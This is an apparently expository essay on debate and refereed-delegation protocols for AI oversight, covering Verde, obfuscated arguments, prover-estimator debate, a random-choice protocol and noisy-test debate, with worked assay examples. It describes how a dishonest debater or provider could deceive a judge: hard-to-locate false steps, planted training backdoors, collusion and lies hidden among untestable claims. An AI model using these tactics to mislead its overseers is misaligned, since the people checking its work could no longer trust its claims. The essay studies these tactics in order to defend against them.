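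In the paper's example, a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is optimistic, because the bound depends on how long the judge's final calculation would have been. If that calculation would have taken n³ gates, the bound is 63 bits. Both numbers are still far below a million, and a person could read 63 bits in seconds.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who can see the whole input. The paper's open problems include what happens when the debaters have limited computing power and how queries to an outside oracle would affect the total.

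### Two providers and a referee

Computer scientists developed much the same idea, called refereed delegation, for a commercial problem. A customer pays two companies to run the same long program. *Specular* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the customer accepts the results if they agree. If they differ, the customer searches for the point where the two runs diverged, halving the range each time, and then reruns that single step to see who was right. The customer gets the correct result as long as one company is honest.

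Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a version for ordinary computer programs in 2013, and several systems for processing blockchain transactions, including Arbitrum and Optimism, build on it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training neural networks. A provider hired to train a model could stop early or plant a backdoor, and the customer usually can't afford to repeat the training to check.

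Verde has the providers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model during training. They send the referee only a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that would change if anything in the snapshot changed. Suppose training takes 8,000 steps and each provider saves 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The providers rerun the 400 steps before it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then find the first of these new checkpoints that differs and rerun the 20 steps before it one at a time. This identifies the first training step on which they disagree, after each provider has repeated about 5% of the training.

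One training step of a large model is still too much work for the referee. It consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices, so the providers send fingerprints of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation where the two records differ. If the providers disagree about what the operation was, the referee checks the customer's specification. If they disagree about its inputs, the referee checks where those inputs came from. The referee has to rerun the operation only if the providers agree on both but report different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

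Verde locates the dispute by comparing the two records, so no party has to accuse another. An honest opponent in cross-examination would probably work the same way, doing the whole calculation itself and naming the first line where the results differ.

For this security, the customer has to hire two providers, which at least doubles the cost. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of running the program once. A cryptographic proof that a single provider's work was correct would cost at least 10,000 times as much as the work. Unlike such a proof, though, Verde needs at least one provider to be honest, because if both return the same wrong model, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, as they might if they rented the same data centre.

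### When honest chips disagree

Verde's referee treats any difference between fingerprints as a sign that someone did the work incorrectly. Without further precautions, two honest providers using different chips would often produce different fingerprints.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among many processors, and the order depends on the design of the chip. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but even a difference in the last digit changes a fingerprint completely.

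Arun and colleagues solve this with a software library called RepOps, which makes every chip add in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps computes many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. It also replaces the chip's own versions of functions such as sines and exponentials.

Fixing the order slows training. A language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer to train on an Nvidia A100 chip and 374% longer on the older T4. The published version supports only one level of numerical precision and one chip per provider, whereas large models normally train on many chips at once. These look like engineering problems that somebody could probably solve.

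Even if a laboratory standardises an assay's reagents, temperature and timing, two cultures of the same cells will still give slightly different readings. The judge therefore needs a rule for deciding when noisy results are close enough to accept.

### Knowing the result before the test

The providers in Verde know their own results because they computed them. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers experiments that the judge can hardly afford. For example, a researcher wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact. Finding the true answer for one protein can require making it, purifying it and imaging it with an electron microscope.

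Two debaters help the judge draw a fair sample of the proteins on which the models disagree. Each debater then says what the true result is for every protein in the sample. At the first protein where their answers differ, the judge runs the experiment, and from then on uses the answers of the debater who was right. If neither debater can be trusted to stay honest after winning, the judge can let the loser challenge one of the later answers, which requires a second experiment.

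This works only if the debaters know the experimental results. Canetti and colleagues also give a version for debaters who don't, in which the judge has to run every experiment in the sample. With the sample size their protocol specifies, the judge needs more than 400 experiments to be 95% confident of choosing a model with no more than twice the error rate of the better one, compared with one experiment when the debaters know the results.

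Debaters can get this knowledge by running the tests themselves. A drug developer that has already done 99 assays knows the results, and so does an opponent with a second laboratory's data. In a dispute about code, each debater can run the program. But if the debaters have to buy the experiments, counting only the judge's one assay leaves out most of the cost of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the debaters' queries as predictions and leave them out of the count. They acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and ask whether debaters whose predictions are only approximately correct would be enough. The framework that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 still gives debaters access to the oracle itself.

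Current models are far from predicting laboratory results reliably. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents descriptions of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and asked them to rank the candidates by measured outcome. The agents had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and access to the web, though not to the answers. On a scale where random guessing averages 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the best agent scored 0.478 on the 100 public tasks. Running GPT-6 Astra at maximum rather than medium effort took nearly five times as long and didn't improve its score.

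The public tasks are harder than a typical sample, because Tu and colleagues left out comparisons that follow a simple trend and chose most tasks partly for their difficulty. Sixteen further tasks used unpublished experiments and were not selected by model scores, and twelve of the thirteen agent set-ups did better than chance on them. The agents can therefore predict experimental results to some extent, but cross-examination requires them to get every result right.

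Predicting the results of code runs is easier but still far from reliable. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five models how much each of 269 proposed changes would affect a machine-learning system's score (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026). The best model's predictions shared about half their variance with the real outcomes, and it correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. If its errors were independent, it would get the direction right for ten changes in a row only about one time in seven.

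An honest debater can lose the debate over one wrong prediction. Suppose 66 of the 99 assays are positive, and the debater predicts 66 positives but includes one false positive and misses one true positive. The conclusion is still true by a wide margin, but an opponent that names the false positive wins, because the judge checks only whether that prediction is correct, not whether it affects the conclusion.

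The opponent also has to predict well to know which line to name, and it would help to know which predictions are doubtful. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, answered 14–26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which questions they were able to answer, since their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

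I think the most worrying result in Tu and colleagues' study is how similar the agents' mistakes were. The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. Two debaters that share a mistaken belief will write down the same wrong result, so neither will have a reason to dispute that line. The judge could then reach the wrong answer without running any tests. Debaters trained as copies of one model would presumably agree even more than these agents, most of which ran on different models.

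An opponent may also have good reason to think the work contains an error without knowing which of the predicted results would fail. For example, the conclusion may contradict a trial that the opponent trusts.

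## When neither debater knows which claim would fail

An opponent that trusts that trial has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but cross-examination requires it to say which line is wrong. If it picks one of the 99 assays at random, it will probably pick an accurate result and lose. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people and named it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

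### A false step that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. They stopped several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, by changing the rules, but they couldn't stop a dishonest debater from building an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying.

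Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number has factors without finding them, and the honest debater offers this test along with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake, but that it's hard to say where.

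Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. Judges had no such clue in the physics arguments.

They also show how to build these arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then splits each the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A judge who checks one at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time.

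A long honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one, because almost every statement in an obfuscated argument is also true. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had around 30 statements each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. The judge could reject both kinds of argument to be safe, but would then reject many true conclusions.

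Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only when a random search would find its flaws. Such an argument must either be short or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Amplification has a similar problem, because a decomposition may include subquestions that the model can't answer, and the person may not notice without working through all of it.

### Results that nobody has seen

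The debaters in the RSA example lack only computation, but when nobody has run an experiment, debaters lack information. Obfuscation then takes no skill, because a dishonest debater can fill in the table of 99 assays with plausible guesses and neither side will know which guesses are wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the problem with a second oracle, which represents what the debaters can work out with their own heuristics. This oracle can answer "I don't know", but a dishonest debater can still answer yes or no. In the worst case, exactly one of these answers is wrong, and the opponent has to check them all. For an assay that nobody has run or can predict, "I don't know" is the right answer for both debaters.

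Current models often don't know which claim would fail. The agents that Tu and colleagues tested cleared the threshold for beating chance on only 34–52% of their tasks, depending on the agent. Agents that used tools or the graphics processor more didn't score detectably better. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, background notes chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by only about three percentage points, and notes that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

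Human experts can be badly wrong too. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected forecasts for the first six replications in a large cancer biology project. On average, researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five with reported results did. Researchers with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate.

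Five studies is a small sample, and an opponent could have won by naming any of them. The opponent's task is hard when most results in a table are right.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting the opponent test whether the other debater could know what it claims to know. In the RSA case, the opponent multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a separate copy of the debater whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The opponent already knows the answer, so it can expose a bluff. A laboratory version could use assays that the opponent has run but not published. The judge would need reason to believe that these are about as hard to predict as the disputed assays, and nobody has worked out how to make that requirement precise. For some mathematical problems, producing suitable questions is too hard.

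### Giving probabilities instead of naming the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a 2025 version, describes a protocol that lets the opponent be unsure. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can check, which in a laboratory means running a test. If the prover got the direction right, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error. If not, it loses the same amount.

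Suppose a conclusion requires 50 positive results, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each result a 2% chance of being false. Whichever result the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only two percentage points. If the prover splits that result into 50 parts with the same kind of hidden flaw, the error shrinks to about 0.04 points. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't locate.

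A dishonest estimator can exploit the same arithmetic. Suppose all 50 results are positive, and the estimator says that the conclusion is certainly false. When the prover lists the 50 results, the estimator says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. These estimates are consistent with its original answer, but each is only two percentage points from the truth, so the honest prover can win very little.

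To prevent this, the protocol requires honest arguments to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors coincide. If 66 of 99 assays are positive, it takes 17 errors to bring the total below 50, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If each assay has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion then has at most a 3.9% chance of being wrong. If exactly 50 are positive, ρ is 50, and the same 1% chance of error in each assay could make the conclusion's chance of error as high as 50%.

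The guarantees bound the prover's average reward. Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim before they reach a test. An honest prover that knows the answer to every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover that sometimes lies, some estimator limits its average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more if each split is small. The prover therefore does best by answering almost every question truthfully.

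This is useful for training a model on thousands of questions, but less useful to a judge deciding about one drug. The soundness guarantee holds on average over questions, so the prover can get away with some lies, and the payoff from a single debate is only loosely related to the truth.

The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to train the estimator. It describes a training procedure to show that a good estimator exists, but every step requires the true answers, which for experiments are the test results. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and more than 10^89 for 99.

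In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages of text. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and training hardly changed the prover. The larger models did no better. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain them. I don't think models this small can settle whether scale alone explains the failure. The provers often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the main claim, so the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments.

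### Picking a sub-claim at random

In October 2026, Li, Xun and Chen, three of the researchers who corrected the prover-estimator paper, published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. The opponent looks only at the structure of the argument and then chooses at random, so it doesn't need to estimate anything.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be, and a number of levels d. The debater defending the claim, here called the defender, states an answer. Each level then has three steps:

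1. The defender splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. If these answers don't produce its answer to the claim under the agreed rule, it loses.
2. The opponent calculates how easily errors among the answers could overturn the conclusion. If the result is above ρ, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

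After d levels, the judge tests the leaf claim that the debate has reached. The defender wins if the result matches its answer. Each run of the protocol uses at most one test.

The calculation in the second step gives a number called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing the answers to exactly those sub-claims would change the conclusion. Now give every sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total of all the weights:

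minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every sub-claim i, and Σ tᵢ over the members of B ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

With 66 claimed positives, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. A weight of 1/17 on each positive and zero on each negative therefore satisfies the condition, for a total of 66/17. No smaller total works, because the 17 lightest positives hold at most 17/66 of the total and must together weigh at least 1. The smallest total equals the ρ in the definition of stability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this is always true.

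The opponent picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. For the assays, this means choosing evenly among the 66 positives. The choice becomes uneven if the drug must also pass a single safety test. A false answer about safety is enough to overturn the conclusion, so that sub-claim gets a weight of 1, which raises the total to 83/17, or about 4.9. The opponent then picks the safety claim with probability 17/83, about 20%, and each assay with probability 1/83. An even choice among all 67 would find a lie about safety only 1.5% of the time.

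### Why a lie gets caught

Li and colleagues prove that if the defender's original answer is false, it loses a run with probability at least ρ^−d, whatever it does.

Suppose the defender's answer to the current claim is false. If the defender fails either check, it loses immediately. Otherwise, let B be the set of sub-claims it has answered wrongly. Reversing exactly those answers would make every answer correct, so the agreed rule would then give the correct answer to the claim, which differs from the defender's. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so the opponent's random choice falls in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

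When it does, the defender has to defend a false answer at the next level too, and the same reasoning applies there. After d levels, the probability that the defender either has already lost or is defending a false leaf claim is at least ρ^−d. If the leaf claim is false, the test exposes it.

An honest defender wins every run if it knows all the answers, its argument stays within the limit and the tests are accurate. The judge can therefore repeat the protocol and reject the claim after a single loss. Unlike the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question, and neither debater's best strategy depends on what the other does. This guarantee is much more useful to a judge deciding about a single drug.

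The defender still has to know the results, even though the opponent no longer does. If one of the defender's 66 positives is an honest mistake, 16 random tests have a 22% chance of hitting it and defeating a true claim. Noisy tests would add more false alarms. Cross-examination would still be harsher, because an opponent who knew about the mistake would win every time.

In addition, a judge with a computer could do everything the opponent does here, so the protocol is close to the spot checks on a single claimant that Chen, Kalai and Xi study.

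### What five assays can catch

If the table shows 66 positives and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the positives are lies. One random test then catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, about 26%, and five tests catch at least one with probability at least 1 − (49/66)⁵, about 77%. The judge with 5,000 dollars, who can pay for five tests, therefore has at most a 23% chance of accepting a false conclusion. Reducing that to 1% takes 16 tests, or 16,000 dollars.

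If the table shows only 50 positives, a single lie is enough, and five tests catch it 10% of the time. The table below gives the figures for other margins.

| Claimed positives out of 99 | Fewest lies if the conclusion is false | ρ | Chance that five tests catch a lie | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 10% | 228 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 44% | 40 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 64% | 23 |
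| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 77% | 16 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 88% | 11 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 97% | 7 |

These figures assume that the judge chooses afresh for each run and may pick the same assay twice. A judge who never repeats an assay needs 14 tests instead of 16 when the table shows 66 positives. When it shows 50, the judge needs 50 tests instead of 228, which means testing every claimed positive.

The limit ρ determines which of these tables the judge will consider. With a limit of 4, a table with 66 positives passes, but one with 65 fails, since 65/16 is slightly more than 4. A defender with 50 real positives always loses, even though its claim is true. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument that a single error can overturn deserves suspicion if each piece rests on fuzzy judgment. The restriction also seems fair for 50 positive assays out of 99, where one contaminated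 plate could change the answer.

It is harder to accept for arguments in which every step is necessary. In a chain of 20 experiments that each depend on the one before, for example, ρ is 20. Barnes and Christiano's example in formal logic has a ρ of 2 at each level, but over ten levels this multiplies to 1,024. The judge would need about 4,700 runs for a 99% chance of catching the lie, and would do better to check all 1,024 statements once.

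Each added level of claims makes checking more expensive, even when the defender claims a comfortable margin. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on 99 studies, each study on 99 assays, and each assay on 99 measurements, with a majority deciding at every level. The defender claims that 66 of the 99 are favorable at each level. One run then catches a false conclusion with probability at least (17/66)³, about 1.7%, and five runs with probability at least 8%. To reach 99%, the judge needs about 270 runs, which would cost around 270,000 dollars at 1,000 dollars per measurement. Checking all 970,299 measurements would cost about 970 million dollars.

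Stronger evidence reduces the number of runs needed much faster than a larger budget does. If all 99 items at every level supported the claim, 34 runs would be enough.

### How much better a protocol could do

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of tests. If the sensitivity at every level is at least ρ, a judge who must be wrong with probability at most ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d tests. This holds even if the judge sees the whole decomposition at once, has an honest opponent's help, can question the defender freely, and can choose each test after seeing earlier results.

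To see why, suppose 66 of the 99 assays are really positive and the judge has m tests. The judge runs each assay with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m. The probabilities for the 17 positives that the judge is least likely to test add up to at most 17m/66, which is m/ρ.

In a second world, those 17 assays are negative and everything else is the same, including what the defender says. The claim is now false, but the judge sees a difference only by testing one of the 17. The probability that the judge accepts the claim can therefore differ between the two worlds by at most m/ρ. For the judge to be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both worlds, these probabilities must differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so m must be at least (1 − 2ε)ρ. The proof for d levels uses a block of leaf claims that the judge tests with probability at most m/ρ^d.

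For a 1% chance of error, the lower bound is four tests for the single table and 58 for the three-level claim. The protocol uses 16 and about 270. A better protocol might avoid most of those tests, but a judge limited to five still couldn't decide the three-level claim at that error rate.

The proof requires each leaf claim to have its own test. If one measurement settled all 99 assays, the judge would need only one. The bound also applies to a particular decomposition, so a defender who finds a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion can get below the bound.

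More importantly for experiments, the bound counts the opponent's tests together with the judge's. An opponent who has already run all 99 assays can name a false claim, and the judge can settle the debate with one test, as in cross-examination. Li and colleagues note that this is possible but makes the debaters' work grow with the size of the whole decomposition.

The black-box oracle is the assumption that fits laboratories least well. The second world reverses 17 results and leaves the rest alone, as though the result of one assay were no evidence about another. Real assays of the same compound often share a mechanism. If a drug doesn't enter cells, for example, dozens of assays should fail together, and a single well-chosen test could reveal this. Li and colleagues think opening the black box is implausible for human judgment, since it would mean something like reading the code behind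 it. Scientists, however, do have partial theories of how compounds behave. A protocol that used these theories might need fewer tests than the bound, but it would depend on the theories being right.

### Lies among claims that nobody can test

Li and colleagues assume that the judge can test every leaf claim. They don't discuss what happens when it can't, but an answer follows from their lower-bound proof.

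The proof puts the false claims where the judge is least likely to check, and the judge never checks a claim that nobody can test. Suppose 17 of the 66 claimed positives are untestable, perhaps because they need a cell line that only the developer owns. The second world can then reverse exactly those 17. The conclusion is false there, but every test the judge can run gives the same result as in the first world, so no budget, however large, would reveal the error.

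An opponent who happens to know the truth can accuse the defender of lying about those 17 assays, but a dishonest opponent could make the same accusation against an accurate table, and the judge couldn't tell which accusation was true.

With fewer than 17 untestable positives, at least one lie has to be among the positives the judge can test. If 10 are untestable, at least 7 lies remain among the 56 testable positives. One random test then catches a lie with probability 1/8, five tests with probability 49%, and the judge needs 35 tests for 99%. If 16 are untestable, only one lie has to be among the 50 testable positives, which is as bad as a table that shows 50 positives in the first place.

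The judge can build this into the protocol by giving untestable claims a weight of zero. If u of the 66 positives are untestable, the sensitivity rises from 66/17 to (66 − u)/(17 − u), and when u reaches 17 no set of weights satisfies the condition. For a majority rule, the judge can more simply cross out the untestable positives and check whether at least 50 are left. But an honest developer with 17 real positives in a cell line it can't share will lose.

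In a deep argument, a tiny share of untestable claims can be enough to overturn the conclusion. To overturn the three-level claim about the drug, a dishonest developer needs false results in 17 measurements for each of 17 assays in each of 17 studies. That is 4,913 measurements, or about 0.5% of the total. If this many untestable measurements were scattered at random, they would do almost no harm, because hardly any assay would have 17 of them. But a developer who decides which samples to keep can concentrate them in the assays where they are needed.

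## When test results are noisy

Every protocol so far settles a disputed assay by running it once and accepting the result. If the assay is sometimes wrong, an honest debater can lose and a dishonest one can win. The random-choice protocol of Li and colleagues is especially vulnerable, because the defender loses as soon as one test contradicts it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a separate protocol for tests with random results.

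### Stating a probability instead of a result

A debater can't know how a single run of a noisy assay will come out, but it may know how often the assay comes out positive. In the stochastic protocol, it therefore states a probability. The debaters go through the agreed procedure one result at a time:

1. The debater defending the claim states the probability that the next result is positive, given the results so far.
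2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If what remains is no larger than the stated probability, the result counts as positive.
3. The opponent either lets the debate continue or stops it.
4. If the opponent stops it, the judge repeats the disputed test many times and compares the share of positives with the stated probability. The debater loses if the two are too far apart, and otherwise wins.

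If the opponent never stops the debate, the last line of the work decides it.

Suppose the debater says that an assay is positive 90% of the time, and the random numbers are 0.7 and 0.6. They add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so the result counts as positive. As long as one of the numbers is truly random and neither side sees the other's in advance, nobody can steer the outcome. This is where the separate copies in cross-examination become useful. Each debater gets its number from a copy of the other that can't see the debate. (A judge with a good set of dice would do just as well.)

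Stating a probability also makes it harder for a debater to blame bad luck for a false claim. A debater that says an assay came out positive can blame bad luck when the repeat is negative. But if it says the assay is positive 90% of the time, and only 300 of 1,000 repeats are, bad luck won't explain the difference.

If the opponent never objects, nobody runs a test, and the conclusion rests on simulated results. The protocol then certifies that the agreed procedure would probably give a positive result if somebody carried it out. This makes good sense for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which a debater leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if about three quarters of them find one. The debater's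 claim was about the share of raters who would see a flaw, which is what this test measures.

For an assay, though, a 90% rate of positive results depends on the test as well as the compound. The parties therefore also need a procedure to infer the right answer from noisy results. The protocol assumes they have one that is right more than two thirds of the time.

### How much the conclusion depends on each result

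A debater could overstate every probability slightly, by too little for the judge to notice. Whether this matters depends on how much many small errors can change the conclusion, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with the Lipschitz constant K. Let O be the real tests and O′ any other set of tests that answers the same questions with different probabilities. The procedure is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′ and every question,

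|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a positive result on any one test).

So if no test's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. The average changes little if a few answers are slightly off, but a single answer can change whether the number of yeses is odd or even. They doubt that it is meaningful to ask for the second statistic when the answers are uncertain.

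The assays show the same contrast. Suppose a drug has to pass all 99 and is certain to pass each one. If the chance of passing each assay falls to 99%, the chance of passing them all falls to 37%. For very small changes, the effect is 99 times as large as the change, so K is 99. Now suppose the drug needs only 50 positives and has 66 certain ones. Lowering each of those to 99% makes practically no difference, because 17 of them would have to fail to change the conclusion. The conclusion is in real doubt only once the chance for each assay drops by about 25 percentage points, and K is about 2.8. If the drug had exactly 50 certain positives, K would be 50.

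K resembles the sensitivity ρ from the random-choice protocol. The value of ρ is 50 for the table with 50 positives and 3.9 for the table with 66. The 3.9 is higher than K for the same table because ρ allows for errors that coincide, while K is calculated as if the tests err independently.

### Twenty million repeats

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge needs on the order of K² tests, however long the work is. An honest debater defending a true answer wins with probability at least 3/5, and the judge accepts a false answer with probability at most 2/5.

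Much of the error behind those odds comes from the procedure, which may itself be wrong almost a third of the time. Taking the majority verdict of many debates improves the odds, though getting from 60% to 99% takes about 130 debates.

A bigger difficulty is the size of the constant that "on the order of" leaves out. The written protocol sets d to 150 × K, rounded up, and has the judge repeat a disputed test 192 × d² × ln 100 times. For K = 1, that is about 19.9 million repeats (192 × 150² × 4.605). At 1,000 dollars per assay, settling one dispute would cost nearly 20 billion dollars.

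| Conclusion | K | Repeats in the written protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Least demanding example | 1 | 19.9 million |
| Needs 50 positives, has 66 | 2.8 | 156 million |
| Needs 50 positives, has 50 | 50 | 50 billion |
| Needs all 99 positives | 99 | 195 billion |

Nobody should plan a laboratory budget around these figures, because the constant is unoptimised. Replacing the proof's bound on sampling error with a sharper textbook one would cut the number of repeats to a sixth. The theorem also has a computer-checked proof in Lean 4 that uses other constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. (That proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, also defines K for one question at a time, which suits a judge with a single table of results.)

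The number of repeats would still grow with K² even if the constants were better. If a small error can change the conclusion by K times its own size, the judge has to detect errors about 1/K as large as the change in the conclusion they will tolerate. The typical error in a share estimated from r repeats shrinks only with the square root of r, so detecting an error one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many repeats. A judge can catch misstatements of ten percentage points with about 400 repeats. If K is ten times as large, the judge has to catch misstatements of one point, which takes about 40,000 repeats.

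Most of these repeats are needed because test results are noisy. Suppose a debater says that a test is always positive when the true rate is 99%. A single negative result would disprove this, and about 460 repeats have a 99% chance of producing one. Telling a 50% rate from a 49% rate with similar confidence takes about 54,000 repeats. For a nearly perfect test, the number of repeats should therefore grow roughly with K, not K².

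If K is larger than the square root of the number of steps in the work, the bound is no better than testing every step once. For the drug that has to pass all 99 assays, K is far above that threshold.

The debaters also need very accurate knowledge. For K = 1, an honest debater in the proof states each probability to within a twelfth of a percentage point. To make this possible, the proof lets both debaters sample each test even more often than the judge would. A debater might conceivably predict human raters this accurately, but current models are far from predicting assays this accurately.

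### Repeating each assay a few times

A judge who only wants to know whether an assay is really positive doesn't need its exact rate of positive results. Suppose an assay gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever the right answer is, and the errors in different runs are independent. (The 10% is only an illustration, and real experiments can be much worse.) A majority of five runs is wrong with probability

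10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

For a majority of seven, the figure is 0.27%.

These small probabilities matter because the random-choice protocol needs many tests. With 66 claimed positives, 16 accurate tests give a 99% chance of catching a lie. If each test is a single noisy run and one failure is enough to lose, a completely honest defender loses 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Running each test seven times reduces this to about 4%, but the judge then needs 112 runs.

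The judge could get a similar result more cheaply, for example by running 60 randomly chosen assays once each and allowing up to ten failures. Noise alone should produce about six failures, while a table with 17 lies should produce about eighteen.

Repeating only the tests that fail takes even fewer runs. The judge runs 18 assays once each. When a result contradicts the defender, the judge runs that assay seven more times and goes by the majority of those seven. An honest defender will usually face one or two such checks. The judge misses a lie if the first run of the assay testing it happens to come out positive, so this rule needs 18 assays instead of 16.

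| Rule | Runs if the claim is true | True claim rejected | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 assays once, one failure loses | at most 16 | 81% | 0.3% |
| 16 assays seven times, one lost majority loses | at most 112 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 60 assays once, ten failures allowed | 60 | 3% | 1.1% |
| 18 assays once, seven more runs after a failure | about 31 on average | 0.5% | 0.9% |

(The last column assumes that exactly 17 of the 66 claimed positives are lies.)

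The first rule reliably rejects false claims only because it rejects nearly every claim. A laboratory that used it would conclude that most developers were dishonest.

Forgiving ten failures protects the defender against honest mistakes as well as against noise, and the table leaves out the first advantage. If the defender has made one honest mistake, repeating the assay will only confirm it, and the defender will lose under any rule that punishes a single confirmed failure.

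The judge with 5,000 dollars can afford only five runs. Running five different assays once each rejects a true claim 41% of the time and accepts a false one 16% of the time. Running one assay five times almost never rejects a true claim, but accepts a false one 74% of the time. No way of dividing five runs among assays comes close to the 1% error that 31 runs achieve.

### Errors that every repeat shares

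All these figures depend on the assumption that a second run can go right when the first goes wrong. But if the laboratory's stock of cells has lost the receptor that a drug acts on, every run will be negative even if the drug works, so repeating the test will not correct the error.

Even a small share of such errors makes repeating an assay much less effective. Suppose the overall error rate is still 10%, but in 2% of assays something makes every run wrong, and the remaining errors vary from run to run. A majority of seven runs is then wrong 2.1% of the time instead of 0.27%. An honest defender facing 16 assays, each run seven times, loses 29% of the time instead of 4%. More repeats would barely help, because the error rate for each assay can't fall below 2%.

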